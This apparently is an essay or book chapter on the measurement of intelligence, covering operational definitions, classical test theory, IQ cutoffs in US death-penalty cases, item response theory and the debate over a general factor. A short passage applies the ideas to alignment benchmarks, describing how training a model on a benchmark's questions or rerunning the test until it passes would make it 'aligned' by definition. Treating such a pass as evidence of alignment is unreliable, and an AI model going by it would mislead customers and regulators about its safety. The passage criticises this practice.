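The chemist John Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, without much more fuel, so its melting point could not be four and a half times the temperature of red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied. Daniell could say this without a better thermometer because he knew how silver behaved in a fire. Chang concludes that practical operations other than measurement also give a concept meaning, and that people can use them to check a new measure.

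An intelligence test can be checked in the same way, though less well. If a test regularly put children who reached college at sixteen below children who could not do long division, few people would trust it, however its makers defined intelligence. But people disagree much more about which child is clever, as the parents and teachers in San Jose did, than about whether silver has melted. Everyday judgements can therefore expose a very bad test but are little help in choosing between two reasonable ones.

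The philosopher Uljana Feest has defended the early operationalists by arguing that they used their definitions as research tools, "partially and temporarily specifying" what they meant. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, defined hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. He did not deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. A rat that has gone twelve hours without food may be too ill to be hungry. When a definition fails in this way, a researcher can replace it with a better one.

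Boring's "at the start" fits this reading well. But if a test score is only a sign of intelligence, its users need evidence that it is a good sign. Boring's definition had let them put off this question, which psychologists took up again in the 1950s as construct validity.

The moderate operationalist would put the question off for longer. She defines intelligence as the score for now because she doesn't know what produces the scores. She doesn't deny that something does, and as evidence accumulates she may become confident enough to define intelligence by whatever that is. This seems a sensible policy for a young science, but it can become a habit, because a researcher who can always say she only meant the score is under little pressure to find out what produces it. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) lists operationalist thinking among the reasons why psychologists have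 made so little use of psychometrics, the mathematical study of testing.

A provisional definition therefore needs a condition for abandoning it. Boring explained how to extend his definition but never named a result that would have made him abandon it.

### The everyday meaning of the word

Boring knew that the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" was much broader than his definition. He thought no harm would follow if people remembered the difference. They didn't, and he blamed psychologists as well as the public. By talking about "mental age" and "mental growth", psychologists had encouraged people to think that the whole mind stopped developing at fourteen, even though skill and knowledge presumably went on increasing throughout adult life.

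*Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, an article written after the army tests, describes an "average man" who took intelligence to include knowledge and experience. He knew plenty of people who might do badly on a mental test but had managed their lives well, so he believed that no psychologist could measure intelligence. He was probably right about intelligence as he understood it, but certainly wrong under Boring's definition, which makes intelligence whatever the tests test.

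Terman moved between the two meanings in a single reply. He conceded that the tests did not measure pure intelligence, but he also defended the view that professors are more intelligent than janitors and that successful parents have children with better mental endowment. Readers take such claims to be about more than performance on the Stanford-Binet.

Researchers can reduce the confusion by always naming the test, the year and the conditions, and saying, for example, that children scored higher on the Stanford-Binet rather than that they were more intelligent. This works in a technical report, but much less well when a school or a newspaper repeats the result, because the name of the test is the first detail they leave out. Of the objections to operational definitions, this one is the hardest to answer, because a more careful definition can't control how other people use the word "intelligence".

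### Passing an alignment benchmark

A developer who calls an AI model aligned because it passed an alignment benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is using an operational definition. This is acceptable as a starting point, because other people can see exactly what the developer did, repeat the test and compare models on it. But the developer should first check the equivalents of Boring's premises, which are that the model's scores stay about the same when testers repeat the benchmark or reword the questions, and that different alignment benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order. Otherwise, there is no good reason to talk about a single quality called alignment, even provisionally.

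Passing the benchmark does not show that the model will behave well in situations outside it, or that the model is safe to release. Customers and regulators are likely to take "aligned" to mean both. A strict definition would also make alignment far too easy to achieve. A developer could train a model on the benchmark's own questions until it passed, and the model would then be aligned by definition, even if its behavior everywhere else had not changed.

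## Measurement error and the construction of a common scale

A child who takes an intelligence test on Monday and an equivalent one on Friday will seldom get the same score on both. Charles Spearman, a former British army officer who had taken up psychology, published a way of handling such differences in 1904. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, traces what is now classical test theory to that paper. In this theory a person's observed score, X, is the sum of a true score, T, and an error, E:

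X = T + E

A person's true score is the average they would get over an endless series of independent repetitions of the test. Nobody can run such a series, because people remember the questions and get tired. Borsboom and Mellenbergh pointed out in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004) that a tester can imagine the series for any test, so no result could refute the theory. A true score is also not the same as intelligence. A girl who is still learning the language of the test will score too low every time, and because this shortfall never averages out, it is part of her true score.

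Reliability is the share of the variance in scores (the square of their standard deviation) that comes from true scores and not from error:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Testers can't observe the true score T, but they can give the same people two parallel forms of a test. Each person has the same true score on both forms, and the errors are independent and have equal variance. The two sets of scores then have only T in common, so the correlation between them equals the reliability.

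IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 and so a variance of 225. If the reliability is 0.95, true scores account for 213.75 of this and error for 11.25. The square root of the error variance is the standard error of measurement:

standard error = 15 × √(1 − 0.95) = 3.4

About 95 per cent of a person's scores should fall within 6.6 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true score. Someone who scores 72 therefore has a 95 per cent band of roughly 65 to 79.

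A test's reliability depends on the group taking it. In a selective school where IQs have a standard deviation of only 7.5, the same error variance of 11.25 is a fifth of the total variance, so the reliability drops to 0.80. The test still measures each pupil as precisely as before. A test of AI models that behave much alike could have low reliability for the same reason.

Testers can raise reliability by making a test longer. If they double its length, each person's true score doubles, so the variance of true scores goes up four times. The errors partly cancel, so their variance only doubles. For a test *k* times as long, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

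new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Wissler's study at Columbia measured each student's reaction time at most five times, and the first measurement correlated 0.31 with the fifth. If 0.31 is the reliability of one measurement, then by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of five has a reliability of 0.69, and it would take about 42 to reach 0.95. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Wissler's probably weren't quite, since neighbouring measurements agreed better than distant ones.

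### A cutoff at 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court referred to three medical criteria: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before the age of eighteen. The Court left the details to the states, several of which set the cutoff for the first criterion at an IQ of 70, two standard deviations below the mean.

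In *Hall v. Florida*, the Supreme Court (2014) struck down Florida's rule that a prisoner who had scored above 70 on an IQ test could not present other evidence of intellectual disability. The Court reasoned that a score of 71 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 66 to 76. It cited average standard errors of 2.16 and 2.30 for two leading IQ tests, which imply reliabilities of about 0.98. Hall had several scores, but the Court said only that analysing them jointly was "a complicated endeavor".

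In *Hamm v. Smith*, the Supreme Court could have decided how courts should combine a person's IQ scores, but on 21 May 2026, after hearing argument, it dismissed the case without doing so. Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal trial court called it a close case, looked at his schooling and daily life as well as the scores, and found him intellectually disabled. The dismissal left that ruling in place. Justice Sotomayor noted that none of the experts at trial had combined the scores by any formula. Justice Alito, joined on this point by three colleagues, thought courts could use a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

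| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.95 | 74.1 (95% band 71 to 77) |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.90 | 73.5 (95% band 69 to 78) |
| Lowest score minus one standard error | 69 |

A composite is lower than the average because scoring this low on five tests is rarer than on one. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.90, people's averages over five tests have a standard deviation of 14.4 instead of 15, so an average of 74.6 becomes a composite of 73.5. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the composite a reliability of 0.98, if anything specific to one test counts as error. These composites only illustrate the method, since a real one needs the actual correlations among Smith's five tests. But Alito would have let courts reject a claim unless the composite's band reached 70, so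 the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 could have decided whether Smith could be executed.

The last figure, 69, is the lower end of a band of 69 to 75 around Smith's score of 72. The band extends one standard error either side of the score, which gives only 68 per cent confidence. A 95 per cent band would run from about 66 to 78.

Both sides also made doubtful statistical claims. Sotomayor quoted a brief arguing that, because of regression to the mean, a person whose scores are all far below 100 probably has an even lower true score. Regression to the mean implies a true score closer to 100. With a reliability of 0.95, the best estimate of the true score for someone from the general population who scores 72 is 100 − 0.95 × 28, or 73.4. A composite can be lower than the average of the scores, but for the reason given above. Alito cited a psychiatrist's view that there is "no reason why" an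 IQ score would overestimate intelligence, though the Court in *Hall* had listed two reasons, practice and lucky guessing.

Rules that rely on one extreme score become more prone to error as the prisoner takes more tests. Oklahoma bars a claim if any score is 76 or above. With a standard error of 3.4, a man whose true score is 70 has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 76 on one test, but nearly a 19 per cent chance of doing so at least once in four. Ronnie Fuston had scores of 59, 69, 75 and 81, and the Oklahoma courts refused him a hearing because of the 81. In August 2026 a federal appeals court let this stand in *Fuston v. Quick* (Tymkovich, 2026) because no Supreme Court decision clearly forbade it. The state court had treated five points as the standard error, but in *Hall* five points was the 95 per cent margin, or about two standard errors.

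Random error of this size is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between Fuston's highest and lowest scores. The tests, the conditions or his effort probably differed, and a standard error can't show which score to believe.

If a company required its AI model to reach a certain alignment score before release but could rerun the test until the model passed, its rule would resemble Oklahoma's.

### Correcting a correlation for error

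Measurement error also weakens correlations. Suppose the errors on two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. If a researcher could replace the observed scores with true scores, the sum of products in the formula for *r* would on average stay the same, but each sum of squared deviations would shrink to the test's reliability times its old size. This gives the correction for attenuation:

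true *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.80, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.40 between them to 0.50. The correction barely changes Wissler's result for reaction time, since a correlation of −0.02 stays close to zero at any plausible reliability.

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, applied the correction to 24 children at a village school. Three people had graded the children's intelligence, and Spearman had tested how finely they could distinguish sounds, lights and weights. The grades correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. The grades correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests at 0.25. He used these last two figures as reliabilities:

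0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) = 1.02

One version of Spearman's calculation put the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. He averaged it with other versions, one of which gave 0.96, and concluded that the two corresponded completely. The result became part of his case for a general factor in all mental abilities.

The 0.25 figure is far too uncertain to support this. In a sample of 24, a single correlation of that size has a standard error of about 0.2, and averaging three from the same children reduces the error only somewhat. Because the correction involves dividing by a small number, any error in the figure has a large effect on the result. The corrected correlation would be 0.81 if the real figure were 0.40, and 1.32 if it were 0.15.

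Spearman had also changed what he counted as error. Earlier in the same paper, he corrected the correlation only for his estimate of the errors in each grading and each test, and got between 0.54 and 0.60. To get 1.02, he also treated the differences between hearing, sight and touch as error. This makes sense for a researcher who wants only what the senses have in common, but it counts real differences, such as a child having sharp hearing and poor eyesight, as measurement error.

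Spearman checked the formula with an experiment. A man and a woman shot at a target of numbered bands, both aiming at the same series of numbers. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52. The man's repeated series correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected value was 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or 1.01, close to the true value of 1. This shows that the formula works when its conditions hold. The marksmen's misses were independent, but Spearman recognized that the people grading the village children could have shared the same prejudices.

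### People and items on one scale

Classical theory has trouble comparing people who took different tests. Seventy per cent on an easy test may mean less than fifty per cent on a hard one, and the share of people who pass an item depends on who took it. Item response theory (IRT) puts people and items on the same scale. Its users suppose that a latent variable, an unobserved quantity usually written θ, lies behind the responses. In the one-parameter logistic model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability of passing an item is

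P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where *e* is about 2.718 and *b* is the item's difficulty. A person whose level equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of passing. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(a(b − θ)))

Take two test-takers, Ann at θ = 0 and Ben at θ = 1, and two items.

| | Easy item (b = −1, a = 1) | Hard item (b = 1, a = 1) | Hard item if a = 2 |
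|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the easy item, Ben's odds of passing are 7.4 to 1 and Ann's are 2.7 to 1, so his are 2.7 times hers. On the hard item with a discrimination of *a* = 1, his odds are 1 to 1 and hers are 0.37 to 1, so the ratio is again 2.7. In the one-parameter model, the comparison between two people therefore doesn't depend on which items they take. If the hard item has a discrimination of 2 instead, the ratio on that item rises to 7.4, and the item separates Ann from Ben more sharply.

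In practice testers know the responses and have to estimate θ. Suppose a third person passes the easy item and fails the hard one, both with *a* = 1. Someone at Ann's level would do this with probability 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53, and someone at Ben's level with probability 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44. A computer searches for the level that makes the responses most probable, which here is 0. With only two items, many other levels are nearly as plausible.

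### Adaptive tests and linked forms

An item gives the most information about people who have an even chance of passing it. The information from one item is *a*² × P × (1 − P), and the standard error of θ is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. With *a* = 1, the hard item gives 0.25 units of information about Ben and the easy one only 0.10. To measure him with a standard error of 0.3, a tester would need about 45 items like the hard one or 106 like the easy one.

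An adaptive test avoids this wasted effort. The computer starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates θ from the response, and picks the unused item that is most informative at that level. It updates the estimate after each response and stops when the standard error is small enough. People may answer entirely different questions and still get scores on the same scale. The formula also shows that precision varies with ability, so a test made up mostly of items of medium difficulty will be least precise for people at the extremes, including those near an IQ of 70.

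Linking puts separate test forms on the same scale. The analysis of each form sets an arbitrary zero, usually the average ability of the group that took it. Suppose two forms share three items, with difficulties of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the first group and −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 in the second. The shared items look 0.4 easier in the second group, which suggests that its members are on average 0.4 more able. The analyst therefore adds 0.4 to every ability level and item difficulty on the second form. In the two-parameter model, the analyst may also need to rescale the units. But if the shared items looked easier only because the second group had seen them beforehand, this adjustment would overstate everyone's ability in that group by 0.4, even when it was estimated from questions that had not leaked.

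### The conditions for a common scale

Constructing a common scale requires enough independent test-takers. Even if testers already knew everyone's θ, an estimate of an item's difficulty from 24 people at the ideal level would have a standard error of 0.41, and it would take a thousand people to reduce that to 0.06. Copies of one pupil's answers would not help, which is a problem for researchers who fit IRT to AI models, because many of the models are versions of one another.

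The items must also be independent once θ is fixed, or the probabilities can't be multiplied as in the example. Ten questions about one passage break this condition, because a pupil who misreads the passage may fail all ten. The calculation then counts one misunderstanding as ten pieces of evidence, and the standard error comes out too small.

Finally, the items must measure the same dimension for everyone. A word problem may test arithmetic in fluent readers and reading in weaker readers, and a single θ can't represent both abilities.

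### Whether the scale has equal units

Even if the data meet these conditions and the model fits perfectly, the units of θ need not be equal. Suppose one pupil improves from −1 to 0 and another from 1 to 2. Each seems to have gained one unit. But an analyst could replace every θ with *e*^θ and every *b* with *e*^*b*, and rewrite the one-parameter model as

P = person's level / (person's level + item's difficulty)

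Both versions give exactly the same probabilities, so no set of responses could favour one over the other. On the new scale, however, the first pupil has gained 0.63 and the second 4.67. Binet's age levels had the same weakness, and IRT does not remove it.

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, raises a more basic objection in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008). He argues that psychometricians have never seriously tested whether mental attributes are quantities, and hardly notice that they assume it. People might differ only in their rank on an ability, with no amounts to add or subtract. Michell gives little weight to a model's good fit to test data, because test builders usually start with a pool of items and discard those that fit badly. With enough effort, he writes, they could find items to fit any model, even Louis Guttman's, which requires only that ability be ordered,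 with each person passing every item up to her level and failing every harder one.

Michell had been making versions of this criticism since 1990, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh's paper replied to the 2000 version. They conceded that it applied to classical test theory, but argued that users of IRT treat the claim that an attribute is quantitative as a hypothesis and often reject models that don't fit. Checking a model's fit tests several assumptions at once, which they considered normal in science. Michell answered in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. He wrote in 2008 that they would escape the charge if they admitted that their assumption of quantitative attributes was provisional.

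A more direct test is to check whether the chances of success follow certain patterns, as they must if ability and easiness add together, as in the one-parameter model. For example, suppose Ann does at least as well on item 2 as Ben on item 1, and Ben does at least as well on item 3 as Carl on item 2. Then Ann must do at least as well on item 3 as Carl on item 1. Michell wants psychologists to check conditions of this kind. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a response from supporters of Rasch's model, objects that any procedure would fail with enough data, since no behaviour depends on exactly one trait.

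That objection is fair against demanding a perfect fit, but researchers could still ask how large the violations are. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that scientists ordinarily test assumptions together. But when a model fits only after researchers have removed the items that fit poorly, the fit is weak evidence for any one of the assumptions.

A ranking is enough for many purposes. A school can pick its twenty best pupils without equal units, and a regulator can judge which of two AI models behaves better. But equal units are necessary for comparing the sizes of gains, such as when someone claims that weak pupils gained more than strong ones, or that alignment improved twice as much this year as last.

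## Factor analysis and the dispute over general intelligence

Using a common scale means assuming that its items measure a single dimension, but intelligence tests mix vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and puzzles. The main argument for giving people one score anyway is that those who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) note that it holds for many kinds of task and in a variety of populations. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but psychologists have argued about its cause for more than a century.

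### One factor and the tetrad test

Spearman found the pattern in 1904 at a preparatory school, where he had examination results in four subjects. He also tested how finely the boys could distinguish pitch and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. For correlations involving pitch or musical talent, he used only the 22 boys, out of 33, who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
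|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Spearman noticed that the correlations almost always get smaller as one reads down or to the right. Whatever subject he started from, classics correlated with it most strongly and music or pitch most weakly. He called this pattern a hierarchy and explained it by supposing that all six abilities drew on one common function, later known as the general factor, or *g*.

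In modern notation, if every score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a pupil's score on test *i* is

score on test *i* = *a*ᵢ × *g* + *s*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the test's loading, which shows how strongly it depends on *g*, and *s*ᵢ is everything specific to that test, including error. The specific parts have no correlation with *g* or with one another. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply each pupil's two scores and average over all pupils. The terms that contain a specific part average to zero and *g*² averages 1, which leaves

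*r*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ

Now take any four tests. The product *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ equals *a*₁*a*₃*a*₂*a*₄, and so does *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃, so their difference must be zero:

*r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ − *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃ = 0

Spearman later called this quantity a tetrad difference. With pitch, music, classics and English as tests 1 to 4, his data give

0.66 × 0.51 − 0.54 × 0.63 = 0.3366 − 0.3402 = −0.0036

This tetrad difference is very close to zero, but it is among the smallest of the 45 that the table yields. The largest, from French, English, mathematics and pitch, is 0.11. Even that doesn't refute the model, because the sample was so small. Among 22 boys, a correlation of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.16, more than three times what Spearman allowed for. His data are consistent with a single factor, but they could not have ruled out a second one of moderate size. He also conceded that the course marks from Columbia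 fitted his hierarchy only partly, and blamed this on students' concentrating on the subjects they needed.

### Loadings and shares of variance

In the one-factor model, a test's loading is also its correlation with *g*, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that *g* accounts for. Methods of finding such loadings are called factor analysis. The following loadings most closely reproduce Spearman's fifteen correlations.

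| | Loading on *g* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.96 | 92% |
| French | 0.88 | 78% |
| English | 0.80 | 64% |
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 56% |
| Pitch | 0.67 | 45% |
| Music | 0.65 | 42% |

Music and English, for example, should correlate at 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, and the observed figure was 0.51. None of the fifteen predicted correlations differs from the observed one by more than 0.06. On average, *g* accounts for 63 per cent of the variance. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give 40 to 60 per cent as the usual figure for intelligence tests.

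Spearman's own loadings were higher because he corrected for measurement error. His loading for pitch was 0.94, which would mean that *g* accounted for nearly nine tenths of the variation in how well the boys could tell two tones apart. He concluded that a few minutes of testing with a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, was almost as good a guide to a child's intelligence as the child's rank in arithmetic. But he had not measured the boys' pitch discrimination twice, so he had to guess how large the errors were.

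### Several factors and the choice of axes

Spearman knew that closely related tests could share something besides *g*. At the same school, two kinds of Latin work correlated at 0.66, two kinds of French work at 0.71, and the Latin with the French at only 0.59. Corrected for attenuation, the correlation between what the two kinds of Latin work had in common and what the two kinds of French work had in common was 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86. Squaring this gives 0.74, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language.

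Spearman treated such overlaps as exceptions, but Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thought they were typical. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938) he analysed 56 tests and explained the correlations between them by several separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualization and memory, without a general factor. The same correlations can support both descriptions, so the disagreement was not simply a result of using different data.

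Suppose psychologists give two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.58 and tests of different kinds at 0.40. One factor is not enough, because one of the tetrad differences is 0.58 × 0.58 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.18. With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. Here are two solutions:

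| | General factor | Verbal-spatial contrast | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Each spatial test | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

In the left-hand solution, the two verbal tests correlate at 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, and a verbal test correlates with a spatial one at 0.70² − 0.30² = 0.40. In the right-hand solution, the same correlations are 0.71² + 0.28² = 0.58 and 2 × 0.71 × 0.28 = 0.40. An analyst who prefers the left-hand solution will report a strong general ability, and one who prefers the right-hand solution will report two special abilities. Testing more people could not settle the disagreement, because both solutions imply the same correlations.

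Different sets of loadings can fit the same correlations equally well. Each test can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its two loadings as coordinates. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates but doesn't move the points, and the correlations depend only on the points. Psychologists call this rotation, and the axes can be turned by any of infinitely many angles.

Thurstone chose the angle by looking for what he called simple structure, in which each test loads highly on a few factors and near zero on the rest. He reasoned that a real ability should matter for some tasks and not for others. This is plausible, but it means the method assumes there is no general ability. His test-takers were also college students, like those at Columbia, and such a selected group tends to produce weaker correlations and so a weaker general factor.

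In the example, the rotated solution isn't very simple, since every verbal test still loads 0.28 on the spatial factor. The analyst can remove these loadings by allowing the two factors to correlate. Each test then loads 0.76 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.69. Tests of different kinds still correlate at 0.76 × 0.69 × 0.76 = 0.40. The structure is now perfectly simple, but the general factor has returned in another form, because something has to explain the correlation between verbal and spatial ability. Thurstone found the same pattern when he studied schoolchildren, and he came to accept a general factor behind his primary abilities.

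### The hierarchical compromise

Most psychologists now arrange abilities in levels. The American psychologist John Carroll did the most to establish this view with *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), for which he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data. He put narrow abilities such as spelling or memory span at the bottom, about eight broad abilities above them, and *g* at the top.

Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, proposed two of the broad abilities. (He was not related to the Cattell of the Columbia tests.) Fluid ability is skill at solving new problems by reasoning, and crystallized ability is a person's store of acquired knowledge. Cattell's student John Horn extended the list, and psychologists later merged their work with Carroll's into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which many test publishers now use.

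Although the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model bears his name, Horn opposed putting a general factor at the top, as Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Than "Just 1 g"?*. Changes in ability with age give his view some support. Fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, while crystallized ability tends to keep improving, which is harder to explain if both mainly reflect one underlying ability.

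It is also unclear which ability comes closest to *g*. Fluid reasoning is the closest of the broad abilities, and some analysts cannot distinguish it from *g* statistically. Among individual tests, however, vocabulary and other tests of knowledge tend to have the highest loadings on *g*. The size of *g* also depends on the model. In the example with four tests, the general factor accounts for 49 per cent of each test's variance in the unrotated solution. If it instead sits above two factors that depend on it equally, its loading on each test is 0.76 × √0.69 = 0.63, and it accounts for 40 per cent of the variance.

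Conway and colleagues consider the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model an excellent description of how test scores correlate, but they object to calling it a theory of intelligence. The model doesn't explain what happens in someone's mind during a test or why the broad abilities correlate.

### Positive correlations without a general ability

The simplest explanation for the correlations between tests is that every test draws on one general ability, *g*. But the statistician David Bartholomew, whom van der Maas and colleagues quote, pointed out that something else could also have produced the same correlations. Psychologists have proposed three main alternatives.

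The oldest is by the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who challenged Spearman in 1916. Thomson supposed that the mind contains a great many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds. One test uses 50 and another uses 32, both picked at random. On average they will share 16, so if all bonds matter equally, the tests will correlate at

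16 / √(50 × 32) = 0.40

In general, if two tests use proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bonds, they should correlate at √*p*₁ × √*p*₂. This has the same form as Spearman's equation, with √*p* in place of the loading. The tetrad differences will therefore be close to zero even though no bond is used in every test, so Spearman's best evidence for a general ability supports Thomson's bonds equally well.

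Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out independent and help one another grow, a process they called mutualism. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They borrowed their equation from ecology:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the present level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the level at which it would stop without help. *M*ᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability *j*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

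*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew each person's sixteen limits independently, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. When the abilities did not interact, the final scores did not correlate. When every *M* was 0.05, the scores correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well.

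The algebra shows why. With these numbers, the solution is

*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × *S*) / 1.05

where *S* is the sum of the person's sixteen limits. Since *S* helps to determine all sixteen abilities, they correlate, at 0.51. In the statistics *S* behaves just like *g*, but it is only a total. One person may have a high *S* because of a good memory and another because of a gift for language, so a biologist who searched for the one thing that all high scorers had in common would not find it.

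The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published the third alternative, process overlap theory, in 2016. It resembles Thomson's theory, but they identify some of the elements. Many different tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while verbal or spatial processes matter only for certain tests. No single process is necessary for every item.

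In their model, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. A person solves an item only by meeting the demands of each area separately, so the chances multiply. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of meeting an item's executive demands and a 90 per cent chance of meeting its spatial demands has a 45 per cent chance of solving it (0.5 × 0.9). Even perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50 per cent. Weak executive processes therefore lower a person's scores on the many tests that need them, which makes the scores correlate.

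All four accounts can produce much the same table of correlations, but they differ over what would happen if someone intervened.

| Account | Why test scores correlate | If teaching improved only a child's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Every test draws on one ability | Reasoning would stay the same |
| Sampled bonds | Tests share some of the same bonds | Scores would rise on any test that used the improved bonds |
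| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Reasoning would gradually improve too |
| Process overlap | Many tests need some of the same executive processes | Scores would rise only on tests with verbal demands |

### Tests of the rival accounts

Van der Maas and colleagues accept objections to Thomson's theory from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of *g*. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although under the theory they should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest, which is odd if every ability uses bonds from all over the mind.

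These objections hold only if psychologists can tell how many bonds a task uses by looking at it. Thomson's defenders can deny this, but they have no other way to count bonds. Bartholomew and his colleagues later showed by simulation that sampling can still explain the correlations. The theory survives mainly because nobody has made it specific enough to be refuted.

Mutualism is easier to test, because it implies that being good at one thing should speed up progress in another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested vocabulary and abstract reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 24, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Among people who started with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and the reverse was also true. The effects were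 small, with vocabulary accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences in reasoning gains and reasoning for about 2 per cent of the differences in vocabulary gains. But a mutualism model fitted the data much better than either a model with a single growing *g* or one in which reasoning helps vocabulary but not the other way round.

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, reanalysed the same data and attributed the effect to regression to the mean. Suppose two people both score 30 in reasoning, and one has a much larger vocabulary. Since the two abilities correlate, she is probably the better reasoner, and her 30 was probably an unlucky score. She will tend to score higher next time even if neither person's reasoning has changed. When Sorjonen and colleagues stopped comparing people with the same starting score, the effect of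 vocabulary on reasoning gains fell from 0.20 to −0.02.

That does not prove mutualism wrong. In the mutualism equation, an ability grows more slowly as it approaches its limit, which is a good reason to compare people who start at the same level. But measurement error would create the same pattern even if abilities did not help each other grow, and two rounds of testing can't easily separate the two explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, a follow-up with 227 children, used the same kind of model, so the same doubt applies.

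The same argument arose again in 2026, when a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported that fluid intelligence and associative learning (the ability to link pieces of information) strengthened each other over time. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) fitted five models to data simulated to match the study's correlations. Only the type of model used in the original study suggested that the abilities reinforced each other, and a model with no direct effects between them fitted very well.

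*Extending psychometric network analysis* (2019) compares models of scores from a single round of testing, and reports that networks of directly connected abilities fitted better than models with a *g* factor in every data set tried. This favours mutualism only slightly, because a common cause such as shared genes could still produce the connections.

Process overlap theory implies that abilities should correlate less among people with high scores. Once someone's executive processes are good enough for nearly every item, the remaining differences come from separate verbal and spatial skills. *How age and ability alter the structure of human intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes a large study that found this pattern. The finding counts against the simplest version of *g*, in which the loadings are the same for everyone, but van der Maas and colleagues can explain it too.

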